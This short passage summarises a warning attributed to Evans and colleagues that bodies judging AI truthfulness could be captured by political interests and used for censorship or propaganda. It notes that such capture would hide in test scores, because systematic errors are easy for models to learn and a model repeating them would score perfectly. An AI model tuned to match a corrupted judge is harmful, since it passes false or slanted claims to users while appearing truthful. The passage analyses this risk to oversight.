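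Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Capture would be hard to detect from test scores. A captured body's errors would be systematic, so models could learn them easily, and a model that repeated all of them would get a perfect score on that body's tests.
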